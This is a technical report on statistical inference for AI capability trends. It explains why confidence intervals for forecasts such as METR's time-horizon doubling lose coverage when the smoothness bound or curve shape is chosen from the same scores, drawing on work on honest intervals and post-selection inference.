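# Whether bounds on AI capability and risk curves stay valid when the smoothness model is chosen from the same data

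## The question and the statistics it needs

Researchers often measure progress in artificial intelligence by scoring successive AI systems on a common scale, plotting the scores against release dates, and fitting a curve. From the curve they read off a growth rate or a forecast with a 95% interval. Risk analysts can do the same with monthly counts of incidents or failures. The width of the interval depends on how smooth the analyst assumes the curve to be, and assuming a straight line gives a much narrower interval than allowing the trend to bend. Analysts often choose the smoothness by looking at the same data they use to fit the curve. Statisticians have studied this double use of data since at least the 1980s, mostly outside AI.

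A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, publishes a series of these estimates. Its January re-estimate, on a larger set of tasks, covered 14 models, 11 of them state of the art (METR, 2026). Suppose an evaluator has a series of about that length and plots it on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady doubling. The evaluator fits a straight line, a quadratic and an S-curve that levels off, keeps whichever fits best, and reports the software's 95% interval for it. Does that procedure still produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time, when the same data were used to choose the curve?

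Published analyses come close to this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four capability series. It ranked them by how well they predicted later points, starting from as few as four or five. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the series, but several accelerating curves also did well on any one series, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. None of the eight shapes was an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) did fit an S-curve to METR's data and preferred it on in-sample error, while granting that the comparison with METR's exponential was not rigorous because the S-curve model had more parameters. Both analyses were open about the choice of curve, but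 the evaluator in the example hides it, so a reader who sees only the final interval cannot tell that two other curves were considered.

The scores can be used in such an analysis in more than one way, most commonly for estimation. If the model is a straight line, the scores determine its level and slope, and the standard error measures how far those would move with fresh noise. A textbook interval accounts only for that movement. METR, for instance, computes its interval for the doubling time by resampling task families, tasks and runs, but reporting a doubling time already means assuming exponential growth.

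The same scores are used to choose the family of curves and to fit the curve. With different noise in the scores, the quadratic might have been chosen instead of the line, and the interval would have been around a different forecast. The line's standard error does not account for this. The problem is especially serious for S-curves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in the early data can give "wildly different asymptotes".

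A more cautious evaluator lets the curve bend, sets a limit M on how fast its slope may change, and widens the interval to match. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume one family of curves, but does have to choose M. If M is estimated from the same scores, the evaluator has used them yet again, this time to decide how much uncertainty the interval should include.

### Coverage and honest intervals

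We can write each score as y = f(x) + u, where x is the release date, f is the true trend and u is noise. The noise includes both measurement error and the real scatter of models around the trend. The evaluator wants an interval for some feature of f, such as its value two years from now.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains that target. For each repeat, the evaluator must redraw the noise and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice between a line, a quadratic and an S-curve. Coverage is therefore a property of the procedure, not of any single interval. It also depends on the unknown f. The same procedure might cover 95% of the time if f is a straight line and far less often if f is curved.

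An honest confidence interval has at least the stated coverage for every curve in a stated class. If F is the class and C is the interval, honesty at 95% requires the minimum over f in F of P(C contains the target) to be 0.95 or more, at least approximately in large samples. Armstrong and Kolesár (2018) take this notion from a 1989 paper by Li and build their method on it in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*.

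Many common procedures meet only a weaker standard. They fix one curve f and show that coverage approaches 95% for that curve as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the curve, and there may be no size that works for every curve. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, give an example in which an analyst estimates the value of a curve at the edge of the data by averaging nearby points and ignores the bias. If the true curve is f(x) = Cx, then for any given sample size, a large enough C brings the coverage of the nominal 95% interval arbitrarily close to zero. A guarantee that holds only as the sample grows without limit therefore gives little assurance to an evaluator with a dozen scores.

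Intervals that are honest over every conceivable curve would be too wide to be useful, so the class has to exclude some curves. The smoothness bound M does this by requiring that, between any two dates, the slope of f change by at most M times the time between them. If the score is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, the slope is in doublings per year and M is in doublings per year squared. Setting M to zero leaves only straight lines, so an evaluator who fits a line and reports the usual interval has made an extreme smoothness assumption without stating it.

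Armstrong and Kolesár advise fixing M beforehand from knowledge of the problem and showing results for a range of values, because no rule that chooses M from the data can keep coverage over the whole class without further assumptions.

### The bias-aware interval

Once M is fixed, the interval itself is easy to compute. A fitted line misses a bending curve systematically, and M limits how badly. Call the largest miss that any curve in the class can produce the worst-case bias, and let t be that bias divided by the standard error. The bias-aware interval is

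estimate ± cv(t) × standard error,

where cv(t) is the 95% quantile of |N(t, 1)|, the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1. The reasoning is short. The estimation error, in units of the standard error, is roughly normal with variance 1 and a mean somewhere between −t and t. Coverage is lowest when the mean sits at either end, so a multiplier that gives 95% there gives at least 95% everywhere in between.

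With no bias, cv(0) = 1.96. Armstrong and Kolesár tabulate larger values: 2.181 at t = 0.5, 2.646 at t = 1 and 3.645 at t = 2. From about t = 1.5 upward, cv(t) equals t + 1.645 to three decimals. Adding the whole worst-case bias to the usual 1.96 standard errors would also give an honest interval, but it would be wider than necessary. At t = 1, it would use 2.96 standard errors instead of 2.646. A narrower interval is enough because an estimator cannot be biased far upward and far downward at once, so most of the risk of missing the true value lies in one tail of the distribution.

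The formula accounts for bias only up to the chosen M. If the true curve bends faster than M allows, t is too small and coverage can fall below 95%.

### Why M governs forecasts

Suppose the evaluator knew the trend's exact level and slope at the last date. After a further time s, the slope can have changed by at most M × s. Integrating this bound from 0 to h gives M h²/2, so the value h time units ahead lies within M h²/2 of the straight-line extension. Every value in that band is possible, because a curve whose slope changes at some constant rate between −M and M reaches it.

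This band is an example of an identified set, which contains all values of the target that remain possible under the assumptions even with unlimited data of the kind observed. More past scores would improve estimates of the level and slope, but the evaluator in this example already knows both exactly. The evaluator doesn't know how the curve will bend after the last observation, and past scores provide information about that only through the assumption M.

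In January 2026, METR estimated the post-2023 doubling time at about 4.3 months. If that trend continued for two years, it would produce 5.6 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 48. With h = 2, the band is ± 2M doublings.

| M (doublings per year squared) | Band around the line | Doublings in two years | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 5.6 | 48 |
| 0.5 | ± 1 doubling (factor of 2 each way) | 4.6 to 6.6 | 24 to 96 |
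| 1 | ± 2 doublings (factor of 4 each way) | 3.6 to 7.6 | 12 to 190 |
| 2 | ± 4 doublings (factor of 16 each way) | 1.6 to 9.6 | 3 to 770 |

The band grows with the square of the horizon. At one year, M = 1 costs only half a doubling each way.

None of these values of M is obviously absurd, and zero is hard to defend. METR got a doubling time of 196 days from the scores since 2019 and 89 days from those since 2024. More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace directly. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

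The two doubling times correspond to slopes of about 1.9 and 4.1 doublings per year, and the middles of the two periods are about two and a half years apart, so the slope rose at an average rate of roughly 0.9 doublings per year squared. M, however, has to hold at every moment, including the two years ahead. An evaluator who sets M to 0.9 is also choosing it from the scores, which is the practice this report examines.

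Real forecasts can miss by more than the band suggests, because nobody knows the level and slope exactly. A straight line fitted by least squares to three years of evenly spaced scores and read two years ahead has its largest bias when the curve bends at the constant rate M throughout. The line then also gets the final level and slope wrong, so it misses by 5.75M doublings instead of 2M. For M = 0.5, that is a worst-case bias of 2.9 doublings. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, implies a standard error of very roughly 0.6 doublings over two years. The ratio of bias to standard error, t, is therefore about 4.8, and the honest half-width is about 3.9 doublings, against 1.2 for the usual interval. Fitting only the most recent scores would reduce the bias from past bending but add noise, and it would not reduce the M h²/2 from bending after the last score.

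### Inside the data, beyond it, and the next score

Estimating a curve inside the range of the data is much easier. To estimate the trend at some date in 2024, the evaluator can fit a line to the scores in a window around that date. With more scores, the evaluator can narrow the window so that both the bias and the standard error shrink. Armstrong and Kolesár show that, in large samples, the window with the smallest worst-case mean squared error gives t = 0.5 when M limits the change in slope. The honest multiplier is then 2.18 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval by about 11%. The identified set is a single point, and the interval shrinks toward it slowly. Halving the width takes between five and six times as many scores.

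Extrapolation estimates the curve beyond the last date, where there are no data for the window to shrink around. As scores accumulate, the standard error goes to zero but the worst-case bias stays at M h²/2 or above, so their ratio, t, grows without limit. cv(t) then approaches t + 1.645, and the half-width of the bias-aware interval approaches the worst-case bias. Even a very large sample therefore cannot narrow the interval below the band in the table. A mistake about M that has little effect on a description of 2024 can ruin a forecast for 2028.

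It also matters whether the interval is for the trend or for the next model's score. A trend interval should contain f at the chosen date. The next score is f plus new noise, so its interval has to be wider. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent of the past, the evaluator replaces the standard error with √(standard error² + σ²), both in the formula and in the definition of t. People easily confuse the two intervals, usually when they check whether a new model's score fell within the forecast interval.

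*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, and it covers only the measurement error for one model, not the real scatter of models around the trend. A score this noisy could fall outside a trend interval of ± 1 doubling even if that interval contained the true trend. A prediction interval wide enough to allow for the noise would contain the next score whether the trend was a straight line, a quadratic or an S-curve, so a score inside it would be little evidence for one shape over the others.

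The noise is also worst at the frontier, where forecasters most want a check. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

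## Why data cannot certify how smooth a curve is

An evaluator would like to choose M from the scores, with a small M and a narrow interval if they lie close to a straight line, and a larger M if they bend. Statisticians call an interval adaptive when its width adjusts to the smoothness of the true curve while its coverage stays at the stated level. Low in 1997, Cai and Low in 2004, and Armstrong and Kolesár in 2018 proved, in increasingly precise forms, that an adaptive interval can barely improve on a fixed one unless the evaluator assumes more than a limit on how much the curve bends.

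### What the theorems rule out

Low studied how to estimate a probability density at a single point when the density's kth derivative is at most M in size. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2008) restates Low's theorem that any interval honest over this class has an average length of at least a constant times n^(−k/(2k+1)), where n is the sample size. The bound applies to very smooth curves in the class as well as rough ones, except those whose value at the point is close to zero. An analyst who fixes the interval's width before seeing the data can already achieve this rate. The data therefore help to centre the interval but do almost nothing to shorten it.

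Genovese and Wasserman proved the same for regression, where the observations are noisy readings of a curve. They point out that the theorem rules out the usual ways of setting the amount of smoothing from the data, such as cross-validation, which picks the setting that best predicts held-out observations. Epoch AI ranked its eight curve shapes in a similar way. The top-ranked shape may well predict best, but its rank doesn't justify a narrower honest interval.

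Cai and Low generalized Low's bound. They took a large class of curves over which the interval must keep its stated coverage, and a smaller class of smoother curves for which the analyst wants short intervals. They looked for a pair of curves, one from each class, that can barely be told apart using the data but differ as much as possible in the target. That difference limits how short the interval can be, on average, over the smoother class.

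Armstrong and Kolesár calculated how much shorter an honest interval could be than the fixed-width interval built for the worst case. In their leading example, the slope is bounded and the target is the curve's value at a point. Even an honest interval designed to be as short as possible for a perfectly flat curve is only 4.4% shorter on average in large samples when the curve is flat. A rule that estimates smoothness from the data therefore cannot produce intervals much shorter than the worst-case one without losing coverage for some curves in the class.

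Their theorem requires the class to be convex, meaning that the average of any two curves in it is also in it, and symmetric, meaning that turning a curve upside down keeps it in the class. Both properties hold for the class with slope changes limited by M and for the class of all quadratics, which includes the straight lines as a smoother subset. An evaluator who drops the quadratic term whenever it looks small can therefore gain little without losing coverage for some quadratics.

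Undersmoothing, a common approach, averages over a window so narrow that the bias should become negligible as the sample grows. It doesn't require stating M, but Armstrong and Kolesár show that at each sample size it amounts to choosing a particular M, which they calculate from the window width. A bias-aware interval using the same M is shorter and has the same coverage.

### Two curves that the data can barely tell apart

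The argument behind these theorems can be made with two curves. Suppose the evaluator has twelve quarterly scores, measured in doublings, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.6, and wants a 95% interval for the trend two years after the last score. One candidate for the true trend is a straight line. The other follows the same line until a year before the last score, after which its slope rises steadily by one doubling per year each year. Both curves satisfy M = 1.

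1. The curves differ by 0.03, 0.13, 0.28 and 0.50 doublings at the last four scores, and not at all before that. The square root of the sum of squares is 0.59 doublings, or 0.98 noise standard deviations. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even the best possible test would detect the bend only about 25% of the time.
2. When two curves are this hard to distinguish, no event in the data can be more than 38 percentage points likelier under one than under the other.
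3. Two years after the last score, the bent curve is 4.5 doublings above the line. An honest interval must contain the bent curve's value at least 95% of the time if the bent curve is true. It must then contain that same value at least 57% of the time if the line is true, because the two probabilities can differ by at most 38 points.
4. If the line is true, the interval must also contain the line's value at least 95% of the time. It therefore contains both values at least 52% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least 4.5 doublings long.

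The usual interval around a fitted line would be about 2.7 doublings long in this example, which is too short to contain both the line's value and the bent curve's value. When the line is true, the interval contains the line's value 95% of the time, so it can contain the bent curve's value at most 5% of the time. Adding the 38 points means that when the bent curve is true, the interval contains its value at most 43% of the time.

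Choosing M from the scores doesn't get around this. Suppose that when the line is true, a rule's interval has 95% coverage and is shorter than 4.5 doublings nine times out of ten. By the same arithmetic, its coverage is at most 53% when the bent curve is true. Many samples from the bent curve look just like samples from the line, and the rule gives the same narrow interval for both.

Armstrong and Kolesár get their exact figures by finding the two curves that are hardest to distinguish for a given gap at the target. With a limit on the slope, these curves are furthest apart at the target and approach each other on both sides as fast as the limit allows. Replacing the upper curve with a flat line halves the difference between the curves at every point without changing its shape, so the procedure that best separates the original pair also best separates the flat line from the lower curve. An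 interval designed for the worst case is therefore already close to the best for a flat curve.

The argument also explains why honest intervals shrink so slowly inside the range of the data. Suppose the second curve leaves the line for a short stretch of length w, bending as fast as M allows, and then returns. Its greatest distance from the line is proportional to Mw², and the number of scores in the stretch is proportional to nw. To keep the two curves equally hard to distinguish as n grows, w must shrink like n^(−1/5), so the gap shrinks like n^(−2/5), which is Low's rate for k = 2. Halving an honest interval's width therefore takes five to six times as many scores, as mentioned earlier, even if the trend really is straight. An interval that assumes a straight line needs only four times as many.

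Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, explain that standard smoothing methods can still estimate a curve about as accurately as if the analyst had known its smoothness in advance, but the analyst can't tell from the data how accurate the estimate is. They also show that this problem disappears under the weaker standard of coverage described earlier, which fixes one curve and lets the sample grow.

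### After the last score

In forecasting, the two curves can be identical, not just close, over the observed period. One can follow the line up to the last score and then bend upward at rate M, while the other follows the same line and then bends downward at the same rate. An honest 95% interval must contain the true curve's future value at least 95% of the time, whichever curve is true. Because past scores have the same distribution under both curves, the interval must contain both future values at least 90% of the time.

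For M = 1 and a forecast two years ahead, the two values are 4 doublings apart, which is the full width of the M = 1 band in the earlier table. Kolesár and Rothe (2017), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, make a related point about gaps inside the data. If a curve is unrestricted between two neighbouring observation points, the effect they want to estimate there could be any number, even with a very large sample.

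### A lower limit on M but no upper limit

The scores can only provide a lower bound on M. If they clearly bend, the evaluator can reject values of M too small to allow that bend. Kolesár and Rothe turn this into a lower confidence limit. They take three dates spaced d apart and compare the curve's middle value with the average of its two outer values. If these differ by g, then M must be at least 2g/d².

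Suppose the true trend stands at 0, 2 and 6 doublings at three dates two years apart. The middle value is 1 below the average of the outer two, so M must be at least 0.5. When scores are noisy, the evaluator has to allow for error in that gap. If there are four scores at each date, again with a noise standard deviation of 0.6, and their averages are exactly 0, 2 and 6, the estimated lower bound on M is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to infinity. With only one score at each date, the interval starts at zero, so the evaluator can't reject a straight line. In practice, Kolesár and Rothe average neighbouring observations and combine several such comparisons, using a critical value that allows for the number of comparisons.

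The interval has no upper end because sharp bends can be too small to detect. If a trend oscillates around a straight line four times a year, its slope can change at up to 10 doublings per year squared while the trend stays within 0.016 doublings of the line. That is about 1% of the time horizon, far below the noise in any score. A curve can also bend sharply after the last score, where there is no data to show it. The 0.9 doublings per year squared implied by METR's two doubling times is therefore an estimate of a lower bound on M. Noise aside, it is evidence against smaller values of M but not against larger ones.

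This makes it easy to misread a test that detects no curvature. Kolesár and Rothe reanalysed a study of unemployment benefits in Austria, where some workers aged 50 or over could claim for 209 weeks instead of 30. Their test could not reject a straight-line relation between age and time unemployed, which they attributed to the small number of observations at each age. They still allowed for curvature, using 8 and 16 as reasonable values of M, in units of weeks per year of age squared, and 1 and 32 as checks. At M = 1 the interval for the effect was 9.7 to 21.0 extra weeks of unemployment, and at M = 16 it was 2.9 to 22.9. An evaluator who finds no significant bend in a dozen AI scores has even less reason to treat the trend as straight.

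### Assumptions that allow shorter intervals

The theorems don't apply if the analyst can exclude the troublesome curves on other grounds. The simplest case is a restriction on shape, such as knowing that the curve never falls. This breaks the symmetry, because a rising curve turned upside down is a falling one. The average of the scores before a given date then estimates a lower limit on the trend at that date, and the average of the scores after it estimates an upper limit. If the trend is flat, the analyst can average over long periods on both sides, which brings the two limits close together and lets the analyst justify a short interval from the data.

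We can reasonably assume that the best time horizon achieved so far never falls, since a record can't go down. This assumption tightens the bounds where the curve is flat, but the frontier trend is steep, so the gain is small. After the last score, it supplies only a floor. In the earlier two-year forecast, it leaves the ranges for M = 0.5 and M = 1 unchanged. For M = 2, it raises the bottom of the range from 1.6 doublings to about 2.0 and leaves the top at 9.6. Assuming that growth never slows would help more, because it would make the straight-line extension the floor, and assuming that growth never speeds up would make that extension the ceiling. But the forecast is often meant to find out whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

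A more technical exception is self-similarity, which Giné and Nickl introduced for this problem in 2010 to construct an adaptive confidence band, a set of intervals that contains the whole curve. Roughly, a curve is self-similar if the roughness visible at coarse scales continues at fine scales. For every small h, smoothing the curve over a window of width h must change it somewhere by at least a fixed multiple of h^γ, where γ measures the curve's smoothness. The analyst can then infer the bias in a narrow window from how much the estimate changes between two wide ones.

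Bull (2012), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, showed that a weaker version of this condition is enough, and that relaxing that version even slightly makes adaptive bands impossible again. Bull also gives the best argument for accepting the condition, which is that a natural way of drawing curves at random produces one that violates it with probability zero. Bull thinks the condition may be believable in finance or turbulence, where researchers already expect fractal behaviour, but adds that the structure of a particular problem could still produce a curve that violates it.

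Giné and Nickl's condition may not suit AI progress. It excludes exact straight lines, because smoothing a straight line with a symmetric window leaves it unchanged. It therefore excludes steady exponential growth, the model METR uses to report a doubling time, because the logarithm of such growth is a straight line. With only a dozen scores, there are also very few scales at which to observe roughness. The condition applies only over the range of the data, so a forecaster would have to assume separately that the curve behaves the same way afterwards.

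Hoffmann and Nickl instead keep the smooth curves and remove the rough curves that lie too close to them. They prove that adaptive bands exist only if the excluded zone is at least about as wide as the error in estimating a rough curve. The analyst therefore has to assume that the true curve is either smooth or rough enough for the data to show the roughness. That assumption would be hard to defend for AI capabilities. The bent curve in the twelve-score example stays within half a doubling of the line before the last score, and it represents a recent, modest acceleration, which forecasters have good reason to consider.

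Self-similarity also replaces one unknown constant with another. Let ε measure how much roughness the analyst assumes must be visible, relative to the most that the smoothness bound allows. Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proves that an adaptive band must be wider than a band built with the smoothness known, by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)). For curves with a limited change in slope, γ is 2 and the exponent is −1/5, so an ε ten times smaller makes the band about 58% wider, and an ε a thousand times smaller makes it about four times wider. The band stops widening only when it is about as wide as one built for the roughest curves the analyst allows. The analyst can't determine ε from the data either. A band that has to be valid for a small ε must be as wide as that ε requires, even when the true curve satisfies the condition with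 a larger one.

A data-driven M can also be honest under an assumption that connects local bending to the overall shape of the curve. *Supplemental Materials for "Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression"* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2019) analyses a rule of thumb that fits one polynomial to all the data and uses its largest curvature as M. In large samples, the resulting interval is honest if the true curve, near the point of interest, never bends faster than that polynomial approximation does at its most curved. The analyst can also multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but has to choose the factor. In a forecast, the point of interest lies beyond the data, so using the rule means assuming that AI progress in the next two years will not bend faster than the polynomial fitted to its past does at its most curved.

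Genovese and Wasserman suggest a weaker goal for the band. It may miss the true curve if it contains a simpler version of it, without the isolated features that noise in the data makes undetectable. Their procedure tests simple models first and moves to a more complex one only when the simple one fails, which they note is close to what many analysts already do. This makes the practice valid, but only for the weaker goal. It also doesn't help with forecasts, because their bands cover the curve only at the points where there are observations.

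### Setting M from knowledge of the subject

Kolesár and Rothe conclude, as Armstrong and Kolesár do, that M has to come from knowledge of the subject and that analysts should show results for a range of values. Their main example is a study of Britain's 1947 rise in the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 and its effect on earnings. The curve is average log earnings by the year in which a worker turned 14, and the effect is the jump in 1947. With about 74,000 workers, their estimate of the lower bound on M was 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.0013 to infinity. They reported four intervals:

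| M | Kolesár and Rothe's view of the value | 95% interval for the effect on log earnings | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | very optimistic | −0.044 to 0.118 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | reasonable | −0.060 to 0.190 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | reasonable | −0.081 to 0.239 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | very conservative | −0.269 to 0.428 | 0.70 |

The interval's length varies by a factor of more than four, and even data on 74,000 workers could not rule out the most optimistic value of M. But every interval contains zero, so readers who disagree about M can still agree that the study doesn't establish an effect. Other conclusions depend more on M. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study that had found that help with applying for Head Start, an American preschool programme, reduced child mortality. The uncertainty was much larger than originally reported unless M was so small that the curve was nearly straight.

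Genovese and Wasserman object that analysts are not firmly committed to their smoothness assumptions and can hardly check them, which makes the widths of honest bands "essentially arbitrary". Showing intervals for a range of M values doesn't remove that problem, but it lets the reader see how much the result depends on M. A single interval with M taken from the scores also depends on that choice, but doesn't show the reader how much.

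Kolesár and Rothe make M easier to judge by translating it into a distance from a straight line. Over any one year, a curve in the class can stray by at most M/8 from the line joining its values at the start and end. For the time horizon, M = 1 means that the trend never strays more than an eighth of a doubling, or about 9%, from steady exponential growth within a year. That is a fairly strong claim about a field where a new training method can change the pace. Even so, it allows a two-year forecast to miss by a factor of 4 in either direction. An expert who thinks the trend could stray by half a doubling within a year needs M to be at least 4, which widens the two-year band to 8 doublings each way, or a factor of 256.

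## Valid intervals after model selection, and what they cover

Many evaluators would rather not choose M, so they use the scores to pick a curve from a short list, such as a line, a quadratic and a cubic. Statisticians have developed intervals that stay valid after such a choice, even when nobody can say exactly how the analyst made it. But the coverage guarantee applies only to the value on the chosen curve, which can be far from the true trend.

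### Why the ordinary interval fails

Textbook intervals assume that the analyst fixed the model before seeing the data. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, point out that this rarely happens. Analysts run selection algorithms, look at residual plots, and sometimes decide afterwards that a variable wasn't worth the cost of collecting it. They often do all three in one analysis.

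Suppose an evaluator fits a quadratic and keeps the curvature term only if it is significant at the 5% level. If the true trend is straight, the true curvature is zero, and the evaluator keeps the term in 5% of samples. In every one of those samples, the ordinary 95% interval for the curvature misses the true value, because the term is significant only when its interval excludes zero. If only the quadratic fits are published, the published curvature intervals therefore have 0% coverage instead of 95%.

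Longer lists make the problem worse. In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines (2023) simulated 30 observations with ten candidate predictors, none of which had any effect, and selected among them with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. The ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value about 64% of the time. With 1,000 observations, coverage was about 50%, so more data didn't help. When four of the predictors had real effects, coverage was about 93% at both sample sizes.

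### Rerunning the selection does not repair it

Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, proved that the data cannot be used to reliably estimate how the final estimate would vary if the whole procedure, including model selection, were rerun. An interval therefore can't be reliably widened to match that variation. They studied linear regression in which a series of significance tests chooses among nested models, such as polynomials of increasing degree.

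For any one true curve, some estimates of the final estimate's distribution become accurate as the sample grows. But none becomes accurate for all curves at once, even among curves very close to the simpler model. The difficulty arises when the curvature is about as large as its standard error, because the scores then can't show whether the curvature is zero, and the distribution depends heavily on whether it is.

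Leeb and Pötscher also give lower limits on how often an estimate of the distribution must be off by more than a fixed amount. With two models and a 5% test, any estimate that is accurate in large samples for each fixed curve must be off in at least 5% of samples for the worst nearby curve. A looser cutoff of 1.41 standard errors, roughly the one implied by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), raises that limit to 16%. These percentages are small only because the test seldom picks the larger model. Among samples where a given model was chosen, the lower limits are as high as 50% or 100%, depending on the case.

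The result also covers randomized estimates, so no bootstrap or other resampling scheme avoids it, even one that repeats the choice of curve in every resample. It extends to AIC and to lists of models that are not nested. Their companion paper, *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), has similar results for the post-selection estimator's distribution over all samples, whichever model is chosen.

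There is an exception when the estimate of interest is uncorrelated with the estimates of the terms being tested. If scores are evenly spaced, a line and a quadratic give exactly the same growth rate at the middle of the period, so choosing between them does not affect that estimate. The exception does not apply to forecasts, which are strongly correlated with the tested terms. With twelve quarterly scores, the error in a quadratic's two-year forecast has a correlation of 0.97 with the error in its curvature.

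### The constant K

Berk and colleagues don't try to estimate the distribution. They make the interval wide enough for any selection rule at all.

Berk and colleagues study linear regression, where the fitted curve is a weighted sum of columns and each weight is called a coefficient. For a trend, the columns could be a constant, the date and the date squared. A submodel keeps some of the columns. A column generally has a different coefficient in each submodel, because the coefficient's meaning depends on which other columns are included. Berk and colleagues therefore treat the slope in a line and the slope in a quadratic as two different quantities, each with its own estimate and target.

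For every coefficient in every submodel, take the estimate minus its target and divide by the standard error. This is the coefficient's t-statistic. K is the smallest number for which

P(the largest |t| over all coefficients in all submodels ≤ K) ≥ 0.95.

The interval for any coefficient the analyst reports is then

estimate ± K × standard error.

The proof is that, whichever submodel the analyst picks, the largest |t| in it cannot exceed the largest |t| over all submodels, which is at most K in 95% of samples. This holds for any selection rule, so the analyst may choose by eye, try several algorithms or change their mind. K depends on the columns, the list of submodels, the confidence level and the quality of the noise estimate, but not on the scores.

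K is smallest when the columns are uncorrelated. A coefficient is then the same in every submodel, so there are only as many distinct coefficients as columns. At the other end is the Scheffé bound, from an older method that covers every possible weighted combination of the columns at once. For a known noise level and 95% coverage, the range is:

| Columns | Coefficients across all submodels | Smallest possible K | Scheffé bound |
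| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 2.80 | 4.28 |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 3.02 | 5.60 |

For a large number of columns d, the lower end of K's range grows like √(2 log d) and the upper end like √d. Berk and colleagues constructed columns for which K reaches about 64% of √d, and proved that K cannot exceed about 87% of √d in the limit. For ten moderately correlated predictors, García Rasines computed a K between 3.5 and 3.6. In the simulations with no real effects, intervals using K had 95% to 98% coverage.

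An analyst who used one mild selection rule gets much wider intervals than that rule requires. Berk and colleagues defend the extra width partly by arguing that published work probably involves more looking at the data than anyone reports. They also show that the full K is needed when an analyst chooses whichever model contains the most significant coefficient, which they call "significance hunting".

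A shorter list of candidate models allows a smaller K, and so a narrower interval, as long as the analyst fixes the list without looking at the scores. One of their examples is choosing the degree of a polynomial, where p columns give only p submodels instead of 2^p. An evaluator who chooses between a line and a quadratic for a two-year forecast from twelve quarterly scores needs a K of only about 2.23.

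### Assumptions and extensions

Berk and colleagues assume independent, normal errors with equal variance, but they don't assume that any model on the list is correct. They need an estimate of the noise that is independent of all the fitted coefficients, and this is hard to get. It usually comes from the scatter around the largest model, which requires the largest model to be correct. They also suggest using repeated observations under identical conditions. For AI scores, repeated runs of one system would capture only measurement error, not the scatter of systems around the trend.

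*Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger, 2016) relaxes most of these requirements for large samples. Its intervals allow non-normal errors with unequal variances and stay valid even if every model on the list is wrong. They estimate the noise from the scatter around the chosen model. If that model is wrong, the scatter includes its lack of fit, so the noise estimate is too large and the interval tends to be too wide. The method also handles yes-or-no data, such as whether a system completed a task, and lets the analyst use the data to choose the function that turns the predictors into a probability. The list of models must still be finite and fixed, and the observations must be independent.

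*Valid Post-Selection Inference in Model-Free Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2020) treats the predictors as random, allows some forms of dependence between observations, and lets the number of candidate predictors grow almost exponentially with the sample size. Its method uses the errors in two sets of averages, one of products of predictors and the other of products of predictors with the outcome. These averages are the same whichever submodel the analyst picks, so the method doesn't have to search through every submodel, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of predictors instead of exponentially. However, it produces a region for all the coefficients together, which doesn't directly give an interval for each one.

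Allowing for dependence between observations matters for AI trends, because successive systems from one developer share methods and training data. But with a dozen scores, an evaluator can't rely much on large-sample results and would find it hard even to estimate the dependence.

### Adjusting for the model that was chosen

Intervals that use K have 95% coverage on average over all samples, including those in which the analyst chose some other model. For the evaluator who keeps a curvature term only when it is significant, K for the three coefficients is about 2.39 if the columns are uncorrelated. When the trend is straight, this wider interval still excludes the true value of zero in about a third of the samples in which the evaluator keeps the quadratic. The overall guarantee holds because the evaluator rarely keeps the quadratic when the trend is straight.

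Conditional methods, developed by Lee, Tibshirani, Fithian and others, aim for 95% coverage among the samples that lead to the same model. Suppose the curvature estimate is 2.2 standard errors. The ordinary interval runs from 0.2 to 4.2 standard errors. The conditional method accounts for the fact that the evaluator would have reported nothing below 1.96 in size. For each possible true curvature, it calculates how surprising 2.2 would be among the values that pass the test, and keeps the curvatures for which 2.2 is not too surprising. The conditional interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.7, so it includes zero. This is consistent with Leeb and Pötscher's result, because the method checks one candidate value at a time without estimating the distribution.

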